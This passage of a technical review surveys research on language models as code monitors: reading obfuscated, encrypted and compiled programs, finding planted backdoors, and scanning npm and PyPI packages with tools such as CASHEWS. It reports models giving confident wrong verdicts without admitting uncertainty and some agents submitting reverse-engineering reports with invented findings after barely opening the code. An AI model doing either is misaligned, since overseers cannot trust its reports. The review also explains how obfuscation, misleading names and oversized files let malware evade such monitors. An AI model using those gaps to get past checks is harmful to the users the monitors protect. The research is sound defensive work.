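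The answers the models gave when they failed matter more for monitoring. Each model saw about 2,700 files with an encrypted address, and "don't know" would have been a good answer for any it could not decrypt. GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer 37 times in the whole experiment, Claude 3 Sonnet gave it 94 times, and Gemini and Grok-2 never did. These four models almost always said "no", so an operator who trusted them would have concluded that the files contained no address. Command-R7B, the weakest at finding addresses, said "don't know" 625 times.

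### When the key is missing

If the key is not in the file, better reasoning does not help. Suppose a program hides a single digit by adding a secret digit to it and keeping only the last digit of the sum. A reader sees a 7. The hidden digit is 4 if the secret was 3, and 2 if the secret was 5. The 7 gives no reason to prefer any of the ten digits. XOR with a random key as long as the text, used only once, hides a whole address in the same way, because for every address of that length, some key would produce exactly the bytes in the file.

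Someone trying to decrypt AES-256 text would recognise the right key, because a sensible address would appear, but there are 2^256 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. Weaker encryption can be broken. For example, analysts can often work out an XOR key that is short or reused. Morales and colleagues included the keys because the test would otherwise have measured the ability to break encryption rather than to read code.

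A monitor without the key can still read the code around the encrypted part. The program has to get the key from somewhere, perhaps from a server or a password that the user types, and then use the decrypted text. The monitor may be able to see that the program downloads a key, decrypts a block of data and runs the result, but not what that result will be. A test run can reveal the decrypted content, but only if the program gets the key during the test.

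### How much models rely on names

Models can also give a correct answer about code without tracing it. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java program that counts the ways to choose two things from three. Its main function was named "binomialCoefficient", the mathematical term for that number. The model recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of tracing the code, which worked only because the name was accurate.

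Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *The Code Barrier*, measured this reliance on a larger scale. They obfuscated solutions to 250 Java programming problems in three ways each, then asked 13 models to describe what each program did and to restore readable code. Other models judged the descriptions for accuracy. The last column counts restorations that ran correctly and whose description also matched the original program's.

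| Obfuscation | Average drop in accurate descriptions | Average share of programs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative names | 18.6 points | 22.7% |
| Added code that never runs | 6.2 points | 16.3% |
| Encrypted numbers and text | 21.4 points | 12.7% |

Losing the names reduced the accuracy of descriptions three times as much as added code did, although names don't affect what the program does. GPT-4o depended on names less than most models did, and its accuracy fell 7.3 points without them. Encrypting values reduced its accuracy by 19.9 points, to 58.8%.

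Renaming was the easiest obfuscation to undo, possibly in part because a model can choose new names without understanding the program, and the program will still pass its tests if nothing else changes. Nikiema and colleagues found that code often remained partly obfuscated even when it passed every test.

The drops in description accuracy may not come from obfuscation alone. According to the paper, each model described the original programs itself. For the obfuscated programs, each model only rewrote the code, and GPT-4o then described the rewritten version. The researchers also changed one of the two models that judged the descriptions.

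### Models and programmers on the same functions

People rely on names too. Le and colleagues gave seven small models 20 short Python and JavaScript functions from an earlier study, in which 50 computer science undergraduates had tried to predict the functions' exact output. Each function came in five versions: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with rearranged control flow, and one with both uninformative names and rearranged control flow.

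| Reader | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Rearranged control flow | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |

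The best model beat the students on every version, but misleading names lowered its accuracy by 12 points and the students' overall accuracy by only about 2. Most of the model's drop was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%. The most experienced students scored highest on the version with misleading names, which may mean that they had learned to ignore names and follow the code. But that group was small, and no model showed the same pattern.

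Le and colleagues also asked whether models and students find the same functions difficult. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when both groups rank the functions in the same order of difficulty and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with students was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three. A similar order of difficulty did not imply similar ability, since Phi-4 Mini matched the students most closely but never got more than 6% of its answers right on any version.

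A monitor's wrong answers do the most damage when the model is confident in them. Misleading names did not consistently make models more confident in their mistakes. On a second, larger set of tasks, confidence in wrong answers rose for 24 tasks and fell for 26. In a small group of 80 answers, however, the new names were especially far from the old meanings and the models' uncertainty was concentrated on those names. Only 21% of these answers were right, and 10% were both wrong and unusually confident, twice the share in the comparison group.

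The seven models compared with students had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The averages also include prompts designed to make the task harder, for example by limiting how much a model could write. The strongest reasoning models did much worse under tight limits on output, so an operator who demands instant verdicts to save money may lose much of the benefit of a reasoning model.

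### Spotting renamed identifiers

Identifiers are the names of functions, variables and other parts of a program. In Java, these parts include classes, which group related code, methods, which are functions inside a class, and fields, which store a class's data. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which identifiers an obfuscator had renamed and recover the originals. The researchers compiled 51 recent Java projects, renamed the identifiers with three common tools, and used a decompiler to turn the result back into source code. This test is easier than those in most work on compiled programs, because compiled Java keeps much of the original structure.

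The researchers scored detection with F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of renamed identifiers that the model flagged, FP the number of other identifiers that it flagged, and FN the number of renamed ones that it missed. Suppose a method contains 50 identifiers, 10 of them renamed. A model that flags 10 and gets 8 right scores 16 / (16 + 2 + 2), or 80%. A model that flags all 50 finds every renamed identifier but scores only 20 / (20 + 40 + 0), or 33%. F1 is therefore high only when a model finds most of the renamed identifiers without flagging many others.

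DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved the highest score, 91.56% on code from one of the three obfuscators, when it could request up to two extra pieces of information about identifiers, such as where the program defined or used them. The same option raised Qwen3-30B's score from between 16% and 27%, depending on the obfuscator, to between 81% and 87%. Letting the model choose what to look at worked better than showing it more code. Giving DeepSeek the whole surrounding class lowered its score by 16 to 20 points compared with showing it the method alone.

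Recovering the original names was much harder, even though the researchers told the models which identifiers to rename. DeepSeek did best when it saw the surrounding class and the methods directly connected to the target method, but it recovered only 16.42% of names exactly. Field names were the easiest, at up to 32.93%. In a smaller test, Qwen and OLMo, the third model, had to find the obfuscated identifiers themselves, and both lost roughly half their exact matches.

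Requiring the exact original names is a harsh standard because renaming destroys information. Many names can suit the same piece of code, and nothing in the code shows which one the programmer chose. In one example, Qwen called a method "getResource" instead of "getURL" and a field "logger" instead of "log". Both count as failures, although neither name would mislead a reader.

A monitor needs the original names even less, because its task is to establish what the code does. A function that sends saved passwords to a stranger's server is harmful whatever its author called it. The original names in malware may also be deliberately misleading. The models that Nikiema and colleagues tested performed much worse without informative names, but newer agents seem to need them less, since renaming barely affected those that Honarvar and colleagues tested.

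Spotting renamed identifiers could help a monitor decide which files to examine more closely, but the 91.56% figure does not measure how well this would work. Every method that Queyrut and colleagues tested contained at least one renamed identifier, so the study could not measure how often a model would wrongly flag a method with none. The three obfuscators also produced meaningless names, usually one or two letters long, which look odd beside ordinary ones. A harmful function with a plausible, innocent name would not stand out this way, so a monitor has to check what each function does before trusting its name.

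## AI agents and human experts reading compiled programs

Compiling a program usually removes its comments and most of its names, so a monitor that receives only the compiled file, or binary, has less information than one reading a script. Two kinds of tools recover part of what is missing. A disassembler lists the machine instructions, and a decompiler turns them into something like source code, with loops and function calls but mostly meaningless names. Working out what the program does from this material is called reverse engineering. It has long been slow work for skilled people, whose results provide a standard for judging AI agents.

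### Nine models and two small programs

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two binaries that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. RPC takes commands through a custom protocol that combines Base64, compression and encryption, and Secrets manages encrypted files. Both contain security flaws for the reader to find. The people and the models used IDA Pro, which disassembles and decompiles programs, and none could run the code. Each model attempted each binary five times.

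GPT-5.1 graded each written report, giving one point for each of seven parts of the program that the report's author had understood. It agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of 200 points. The human baseline for each challenge was the 10 people who earned the most points per minute on it.

| Reader | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
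| Bottom 10 people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

With so few runs, a model could match the top people's average by luck. The researchers therefore used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a model being a full point or more worse. Let

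D = model's average score − top people's average score.

A model passes if the lower confidence limit for D is above −1. For example, the three commercial models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) together averaged 5.07 on Secrets, which gives D = −0.43. The group passed because the lower limit was −0.92. It failed on RPC, with a D of −1.50 and a lower limit of −2.21, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did so badly.

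Tested individually, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed both challenges. They took about 11 minutes on average, while the top people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The other six models averaged more than two points below the top people on both.

Two small programs are a narrow basis for comparing models with experts, and neither includes much designed to hinder analysis. Their source code was also public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that a model had been trained on it.

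Seventeen runs scored zero. In 12 of them, the model made at most two useful requests to IDA Pro, then submitted a complete report with invented findings. Only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, failed this way. A model used as a monitor could do the same, and an operator can catch this by checking the log to see whether the monitor opened the code.

### A better form of the code

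The researchers then changed what the models received. In one experiment, IDA Pro returned the original source code whenever a model used it to decompile a function. In another, the models had no tools but received the whole program in the prompt, either decompiled or disassembled. The table gives the average change in score, with statistically significant changes in bold.

| What the models received | All nine, RPC | All nine, Secrets | Six open-weight models, RPC | Six open-weight models, Secrets |
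|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, one function at a time | **+0.80** | **+0.58** | **+0.67** | +0.77 |
| Whole program, decompiled by IDA Pro | **+2.09** | **+0.84** | **+2.73** | **+1.37** |
| Whole program, decompiled by Ghidra | **+1.93** | +0.20 | **+2.60** | +0.57 |
| Whole program, disassembled | +0.51 | −0.51 | +0.43 | −0.33 |

The largest gains came from supplying the whole decompiled program at once, even though source code is easier to read. Many of the weaker models had evidently struggled to use the tools and choose what to read. Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a single graphics processor, raised its RPC score from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA Pro's decompiled code and to a perfect 7.0 with Ghidra's, and passed the test against the top people both times. An operator with a cheap monitor may therefore gain more from decompiling the program first than from giving the model tools.

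That advice does not suit every model. Including decompiled code in the prompt did not reliably change the commercial models' average, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did worse on Secrets when given output from a third decompiler, r2dec, instead of the tools. The strongest models also had little room to improve on RPC, where they already scored at least 6.6 out of 7.

### How agents and people searched

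The three successful models read about as much of each program as the top people did, but in a very different order. In the table, a jump is a move between two functions at different levels of the program, neither of which calls the other. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Agents, RPC | People, RPC | Agents, Secrets | People, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of functions viewed | 96.3% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
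| Share of moves that were jumps | 82.1% | 6.7% | 73.9% | 31.4% |
| Share of views that were repeats | 8.0% | 85.6% | 5.9% | 76.8% |

People followed the program's structure from function to function and kept returning to code they had already seen. They also renamed functions and left comments. The best-performing agents had tools to do the same but never did, probably because everything they had read was still in their context window. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching".

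When IDA Pro returned source code, the share of functions that the same three models viewed fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, with no loss of understanding. Viewing fewer functions saves time when the aim is to explain the program's main purpose. But a monitor that left two-thirds of the functions unopened, as the models did on Secrets, could miss the harmful one.

Greedy fetching also depends on the code fitting in the context window. On the two challenges, no model filled more than 14.1% of its window on average. To see how often code would not fit elsewhere, the researchers sampled 4,000 real binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, Linux system files, Windows applications and Linux applications. The full decompiled code of 1.9% of the Linux system files and 39.1% of the Windows applications was too long for models with windows of at least a million tokens,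 with the other two groups in between. For models that run on a single graphics processor, the figure for Windows applications was 66.6%. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much room as decompiled code.

These figures probably understate the problem for malware, because the researchers left out packed programs and files that IDA Pro could not analyse. They also measure only whether the code fits, but a model may fail to understand a program that fits easily.

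### Obfuscated binaries

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) asked models to turn a decompiler's output from deliberately obfuscated binaries into clear code. It applied six kinds of obfuscation, in all 63 possible combinations, to 2,092 short C and C++ programs, then compiled each result for four types of processor at four levels of compiler optimisation. This gives 2,108,736 programs, though the paper elsewhere counts 1,564,816. It tested the models on a sample of 500 functions for each configuration.

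Decompiled code generally does not run, so the researchers could not check behaviour as Chen and colleagues had done for JavaScript. They estimated how closely the meaning matched the original with

similarity = 0.55 × E + 0.45 × J.

E uses a small language model to produce a numerical summary of each function, then compares the two summaries. J is the share of features, such as inputs and calls to other functions, that the two functions have in common. The researchers measured readability with a standard estimate of reading effort, based on the number and variety of operators and values in the code.

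The table compares the obfuscated code with rewrites by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and ChatDEOB, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in deobfuscation. The first three rows cover control-flow obfuscation, and the rest cover obfuscation that changes calculations and values. Effort is in units of 10,000, and unobfuscated code averaged 7.75.

| Obfuscation | Similarity before | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatDEOB | Effort before | DeepSeek-R1 |
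|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant branches | 71.0% | 69.4% | 72.5% | 19.6 | 7.2 |
| All steps routed through one dispatcher | 68.2% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| Conditions with a fixed answer | 70.0% | 63.1% | 80.1% | 52.2 | 12.9 |
| Substituted instructions | 86.2% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| Arithmetic mixed with logic | 73.7% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 49.8 | 10.3 |
| Simple assignments split into steps | 60.8% | 57.4% | 85.0% | 7.3 | 5.2 |

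DeepSeek-R1 made the code much easier to read in all six rows, but in four of them its version was less similar to the original than the obfuscated code was. On average, reading effort fell by two-thirds and similarity fell from 71.7% to 69.7%. Such a small drop on an indirect measure may mean little, but models in the JavaScript tests had also produced tidy code that no longer did the same thing as the original.

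The researchers conclude that reasoning ability and expertise matter more than a model's size. The evidence for expertise is good, since ChatDEOB averaged 78.2% similarity while Llama-3.1, with ten times as many parameters, averaged about 66%. But ChatDEOB was trained on obfuscated code made from the same collection of programs, so it might do less well against an obfuscator it wasn't trained on.

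Reasoning helped less consistently. When the obfuscator routed every step through a dispatcher, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, reached 78.2% similarity and beat both reasoning models. Reasoning showed an advantage under the heaviest obfuscation, which combined all six kinds. There, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9%, compared with 58.3% for ChatDEOB and 54.6% for ReCopilot, a model trained broadly on binary analysis but not on deobfuscation.

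To test real malware, the researchers took published source code from backdoors, botnets and trojans, compiled it with obfuscation, and removed the names. On 500 of the resulting functions, DeepSeek-R1 cut reading effort by about 60% but struggled to preserve the meaning of heavily disguised arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved meaning best. Two rule-based tools performed poorly on variations their rules did not cover, although one of them, D810, had done very well on the ordinary programs when the dispatcher was the only obfuscation. The researchers did not ask the models whether the functions were harmful. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

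### Where agents get stuck

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded which ones each agent reached, because a final score does not show why an agent failed. They ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from security competitions. Each puzzle requires the agent to recover a secret text from a program. Simple rules detected practical steps such as running a disassembler, and a language model judged whether the agent had understood something. The language model's judgments matched a human expert's in 53 of 60 cases.

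On the harder of the two puzzle collections, successful and failed runs looked alike until the agent had to understand what the code was computing.

| Stage reached | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the type of file | 100% | 99% |
| Mapped the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
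| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

In failed runs, agents tended to repeat commands and reanalyse the whole program, while in successful runs they moved on to writing a script that tested or solved something. Similarly, the strong agents in the comparison with people seldom reread code. Rereading helped human experts, perhaps because they came back with notes and a new question, whereas an agent that repeats a command gets the same output.

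Extra resources helped agents solve few of the puzzles they had failed. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Claude Opus 4.7 solve 14% of its failed puzzles, and other changes, such as telling an agent not to give up, led to success on 10% to 15%. Benkraouda and colleagues infer that the agents lacked competence, not resources. But $5 is a small budget, so the results don't show how agents would perform with a much larger one. Each agent also had only one attempt per puzzle, so some of the puzzles solved with more money might have been solved on a second try at the original budget.

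Some successes involved little analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact secret, presumably from memory, for 7.4% of the easier puzzles when it was given only their descriptions and not the programs. No model did this for the harder collection. Results on public puzzles can therefore overstate how well a model would do on malware that nobody has written about.

### Larger programs that resist analysis

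Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, avoided that problem by writing 19 new programs, averaging about 16,900 lines of code each, and keeping them private. They also built 44 protections against analysis, including obfuscation and encrypted code. Different compiler settings and protections produced 262 versions of the programs, each with six tasks. The agents could run the programs as well as read them.

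GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the versions, and Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%. Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50 and left weaker models near zero. GPT-6 Astra largely kept its score on protected programs, but each point cost 1.5 times as much. With no spending limit and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, it solved 99.2% of versions in at least one of four attempts. Choosing the right attempt would still be difficult for a monitor, because it has no grader, as this benchmark does, to identify the correct answer when its four readings of a program disagree.

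Removing names from the programs lowered the agents' performance considerably, while compiler optimisation, a traditional obstacle for human analysts, made little difference. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* had found almost no effect from names, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 70.1% similarity with them and 69.7% without. The size of the task may explain the difference, since an agent facing thousands of functions can use their names to decide where to look, while a model rewriting a single function already has the relevant code.

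Success also varied by type of program. In earlier results on the same benchmark, Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 66% of the network-protocol versions but only 8% of the malware versions. The malware task was harder than a monitor's job because the agent had to undo the damage without harming the user's own files. Programs written in C were the easiest and those in Rust the hardest, which Vals AI links partly to how readable decompiled C code is. Some single attempts cost more than $100, compared with the $5 puzzle budget.

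AI agents matched human experts on RPC and Secrets, but people still had a clear lead in at least one specialised area, programs that perform encryption. *CREBench* (2026) tested eight models on 432 such binaries, and the best model averaged 64 points out of 100, against 92 for human experts.

### Searching for backdoors

Most of these tests told the agent what to look for or asked it to explain a program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a monitor's. They planted backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in) in real server software and gave agents the compiled files and free reverse-engineering tools. Some of the files had no backdoor, so the test also measured false positives.

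In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found and located the backdoor in 49% of attempts, but Gemini also flagged 17% of the clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting did so in 46% of attempts and flagged no clean files. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex's true false positive rate could be well above zero. Stronger models have also appeared since. On these figures, an operator would have good reason to investigate the files GPT-5.2-Codex flagged, but little reason to assume the others were clean.

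## Scanning software packages that are too long for the model

Long compiled programs often exceed a model's context window, and so do some JavaScript files on npm. A scanner that skips those files misses any malware in them.

### How a scanner uses a language model

The security company Socket uses a scanner called SocketAI to check new packages on npm and other registries. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, describe how it examines each file in three stages:

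1. The model writes several reports on the file. Each one traces where the code gets data and where it sends data, and gives separate scores for malice, obfuscation and other security risks.
2. The model criticises those reports and challenges claims that rest on assumptions.
3. The model chooses the best report and improves it.

SocketAI passes a package to a person if any file has a malice score above 0.5 out of 1. With GPT-4, it caught 2,089 of about 2,180 malicious packages and wrongly flagged only 3 of more than 2,900 harmless ones. But the researchers left out large packages to save money. Most of the packages they tested had at most 25 files, while some in the original collection had 60,000. The results are weak evidence about the packages most likely to overflow a context window.

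Files can also go unread to save money. Scanning all 18,754 files with GPT-4 cost $2,014. Sending the model only the files that a static analysis tool had flagged cut the number of files by 77.9% and lowered the cost to $482. However, the tool flagged nothing in 60 of the malicious packages, so none of their files would have reached the model.

A scanner may also read the wrong files. Guo and colleagues compared 11 npm tools and found that 21.2% of the malicious packages in their dataset had no malicious code in any JavaScript file. In those packages, the whole attack was a command in the installation settings.

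### Why files grow too long

Tokenizers encode each common word as one token but split random-looking strings into many. "Hello World" takes 2 tokens, while "_0x50e6", the kind of name that obfuscation tools generate, takes 6. This helps explain why obfuscation expanded Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' harmless "Hello World!" program from 6 tokens to 790.

A bundled file can be several megabytes even if every line is readable, because it often includes the libraries that the package uses. The package's own code may be a tiny part of the file.

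When a file is too long for the model, a scanner can split it across several requests, cut off the end or skip it. In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a legitimate package with more than 100,000 downloads a week. They stored their code as a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which the program turned back into code when it ran. The file was 4.5 megabytes, far too long for many models.

### Four steps to a shorter file

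CASHEWS, the normalisation tool that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues presented in September 2026, rewrites a JavaScript file before a scanner's model reads it. It does not try to recover the original source, only to expose what the code does in fewer tokens. It works in four steps:

1. CASHEWS decodes whatever it can, then checks the result for anything else to decode. It might first join several pieces of text, recognise the result as Base64, and then find readable code inside. It stops when nothing changes or when it reaches a limit, such as 20 rounds. Some text can be decoded only by running part of the program, which CASHEWS does in a sandbox.
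2. It separates the file into units. Common bundling tools leave recognisable markers between modules, and CASHEWS uses these to split them apart. It also separates any program it finds stored as text inside another program.
3. It looks for sensitive operations, such as sending data over a network or launching another program, and works backwards to find the code that could affect them. Suppose a file sends crash reports and also contains an unrelated routine for converting colours. CASHEWS keeps the code that prepares and sends the reports, and can drop the colour routine unless the package offers it to other programs.
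4. It shortens long names and values. A very long variable name becomes something like "var_1", and a long piece of text keeps only its beginning and end, with a note of how much is missing. Web addresses keep more of their text because the destination may matter to the verdict.

The table shows what each step contributed on 512 files longer than 25,000 tokens. The fourth column gives the reduction that a tenth of the files reached or exceeded.

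| Step | Share of files affected | Median reduction in tokens | Reduction in the top tenth | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 89.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 17.8 seconds |
| Separate units | 47.7% | 43.3% | 98.9% | Not measured |
| Keep relevant code | 27.3% | 0.6% | 23.4% | 8.5 seconds |
| Shorten names and values | 91.8% | 19.3% | 75.7% | 0.6 seconds |

Decoding takes the most time and barely shortens the file, but the next two steps need the readable code it produces. Separating units removes nothing by itself, so a scanner saves the 43.3% only if it then reads just the three units with the most sensitive operations and sources of sensitive data.

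The third step affected few files because CASHEWS keeps the original code when it cannot determine what is safe to remove, and many of the large files were too complex to analyse within its limits.

### Coverage, misses and cost

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected 4,884 npm files from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. Their main test used the 512 largest, of which 166 were malicious. They tested two scanners, each with three models. One scanner got its verdict from a single prompt, and the other followed SocketAI's three stages.

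The scanners read the original files, then the versions that CASHEWS had rewritten. In a third condition, listed as the fallback in the table, if a rewritten file was still too long, the scanner read its three highest-ranked units separately.

| Scanner and model | Coverage: original | Coverage: rewritten | Coverage: with fallback | False negatives: original | False negatives: rewritten | False negatives: with fallback |
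|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 78.5% | 100% | 36.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 78.5% | 100% | 34.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% | 78.5% | 100% | 34.3% | 24.1% | 15.7% |
| Three stages, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% | 78.5% | 98.8% | 30.1% | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| Three stages, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 28.3% | 22.3% | 20.5% |
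| Three stages, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% | 78.5% | 100% | 40.4% | 29.5% | 22.3% |

Coverage rose from 69.1–85.7% to 98.8–100%. False negatives fell most with the single-prompt scanner using DeepSeek V4 Flash, by 18.6 percentage points. False positives rose by at most 1.7 points, reaching 2.9% with GPT-5 nano and staying below 1% with the other two models.

With the fallback, coverage counts a file as read even if the model saw only three of its units. Some malware escaped detection because the harmful unit ranked fourth.

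The researchers also estimate a net saving of 34.6% from the shorter input, after subtracting the cost of running CASHEWS, but this applies only to files the scanners already read. With the fallback, which brings coverage close to complete, total spending on the models rose in all six set-ups because the scanners now read files they had previously skipped. For the single-prompt scanner with GPT-5.6 Luna, it nearly doubled, from $6.26 to $12.07.

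Few files are this long. Across all 4,884 files, the scanners already covered at least 96.7% of the originals. But attackers can choose a file's length, so a gap that affects few ordinary files may still matter.

### Reading more files or reading them better

A scanner may miss less malware because it reads files it used to skip, or because it understands files better. For example, if a scanner can read only 70 of 100 malicious files, and a tool like CASHEWS shortens them so that the scanner can read all 100, it may catch more of them without understanding any file better.

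| Malicious files | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 that always fitted | 60 | 62 |
| 30 that were too long at first | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 | 60 | 82 |

The false negative rate falls from 40% to 18%. Reading more files accounts for 20 of those 22 percentage points, and reading them better accounts for the other 2.

The real results probably have a similar split. The rates in the test imply that, across the three models, the single-prompt scanner missed malware 176 times when it read the original files and 130 times, or 46 fewer, when it read the rewritten ones.

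Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also compared models' verdicts on the same files before and after rewriting. For the single-prompt scanner, rewriting corrected 27 misses but caused 18 new ones, a net gain of 9. They do not state which files they compared, but if these were the same 512, the other 37 of the 46 came from files that had been too long to read. For the three-stage scanner, the same calculation gives 43 fewer misses, with a net gain of only 3 from better reading.

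The fallback then removed another 37 misses for the single-prompt scanner. These were all gains in coverage, because the scanner used the fallback only for files that still did not fit.

Decoding revealed theft that the model had overlooked in cases like the Google Ads package, but rewriting caused new misses almost as often as it corrected old ones. On the full set of files, most of them small, it sometimes made detection worse. The three-stage scanner's false negative rate rose from 10.5% to 14.4% with GPT-5 nano and from 9.5% to 13.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers therefore recommend CASHEWS mainly for large files.

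### The developers' interests and the limits they admit

All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, which sells this kind of scanning and supported the work, so the company has an interest in the result. Its staff also labelled the packages, and the test may under-represent malware that Socket's existing methods tend to miss. The researchers did report some findings unfavourable to the company's earlier design. The three-stage scanner cost three to eight times as much as a single prompt for similar results, and they called parts of it "vestigial".

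They also accept that someone who knew how CASHEWS works could write malware that it would cut from the model's input. They did not test it against attackers trying to do this. Stricter rules about what code must be kept would reduce the risk but leave more for the model to read. An attacker could also force CASHEWS to use all the time and memory it allows for each file, although its limits prevent one file from blocking the whole system.

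CASHEWS reads one JavaScript file at a time, so it does not address malware in compiled files or attacks that exist only in installation settings. Its developers will also have to update it as new obfuscation and bundling tools appear.

### Obfuscated Python packages

Two studies from January 2026 tried to improve how models judge obfuscated code by giving them knowledge about malware. Both tested packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main package registry, and obfuscated harmless packages as well as malicious ones.

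Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, built a scanner called PyGuard from malicious code and from harmless code that four existing scanners had wrongly flagged. They used GPT-4.1 to describe each piece as a sequence of actions, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it away, and kept 304 sequences that distinguished the two groups. Most of these had appeared in only one group, and PyGuard assigns any code that matches one of them to that group. In unclear cases, the model compares the code with similar examples from both groups.

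The researchers obfuscated about 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages with a tool that renames variables, rearranges control flow and encodes text.

| Scanner | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 mini | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 1.2% | 62.5% |
| SocketAI | 12.6% | 19.4% |
| GuardDog (static rules) | 18.5% | 2.5% |
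| OSSGadget (text patterns) | 14.6% | 84.0% |

On obfuscated packages, GPT-4.1 without the knowledge PyGuard supplies still caught almost all the malware, but it also flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages (63%). On ordinary packages, it flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones. If the test had included only malicious packages, GPT-4.1 would have looked almost unaffected by obfuscation.

PyGuard's remaining errors on ordinary packages also came from malicious code it did not read, because it reads only the Python code in the package itself. It missed 19 malicious packages. Eight relied on another package that contained the malware, six fetched code from elsewhere when they ran, and five hid the malware in files that were not Python.

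In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) describe IntelGuard, the scanner that later did best in the comparison of 11 npm tools. They gathered 8,024 web pages from security companies and other sources, and extracted examples of malicious code along with the analysts' reasons for calling it malicious. IntelGuard finds the examples most similar to the code under review and asks a model whether the code's behaviour fits the package's purpose.

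On a nearly identical set of obfuscated Python packages, IntelGuard missed 2.7% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. Without the knowledge that IntelGuard draws on, GPT-4o mini missed 84.9% of the malicious packages, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged 62.1% of the harmless ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will flag obfuscated code it can't interpret.

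IntelGuard ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a newer model than either of the two it was compared with, so this comparison does not show how much the added knowledge helped. The PyGuard study avoids this problem by using GPT-4.1 both with and without the added knowledge. But PyGuard also selects the relevant code before the model judges it, which may account for some of the improvement.

The two studies share a lead author, an obfuscation tool and much of their method, so they don't independently confirm each other. Real malware also varies more than one tool's output. In the later npm comparison, with the same lead author, IntelGuard's detection rate averaged 81.3% across eight kinds of evasion, compared with 93.8% for all the malware.

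### Harmless code that looks suspicious

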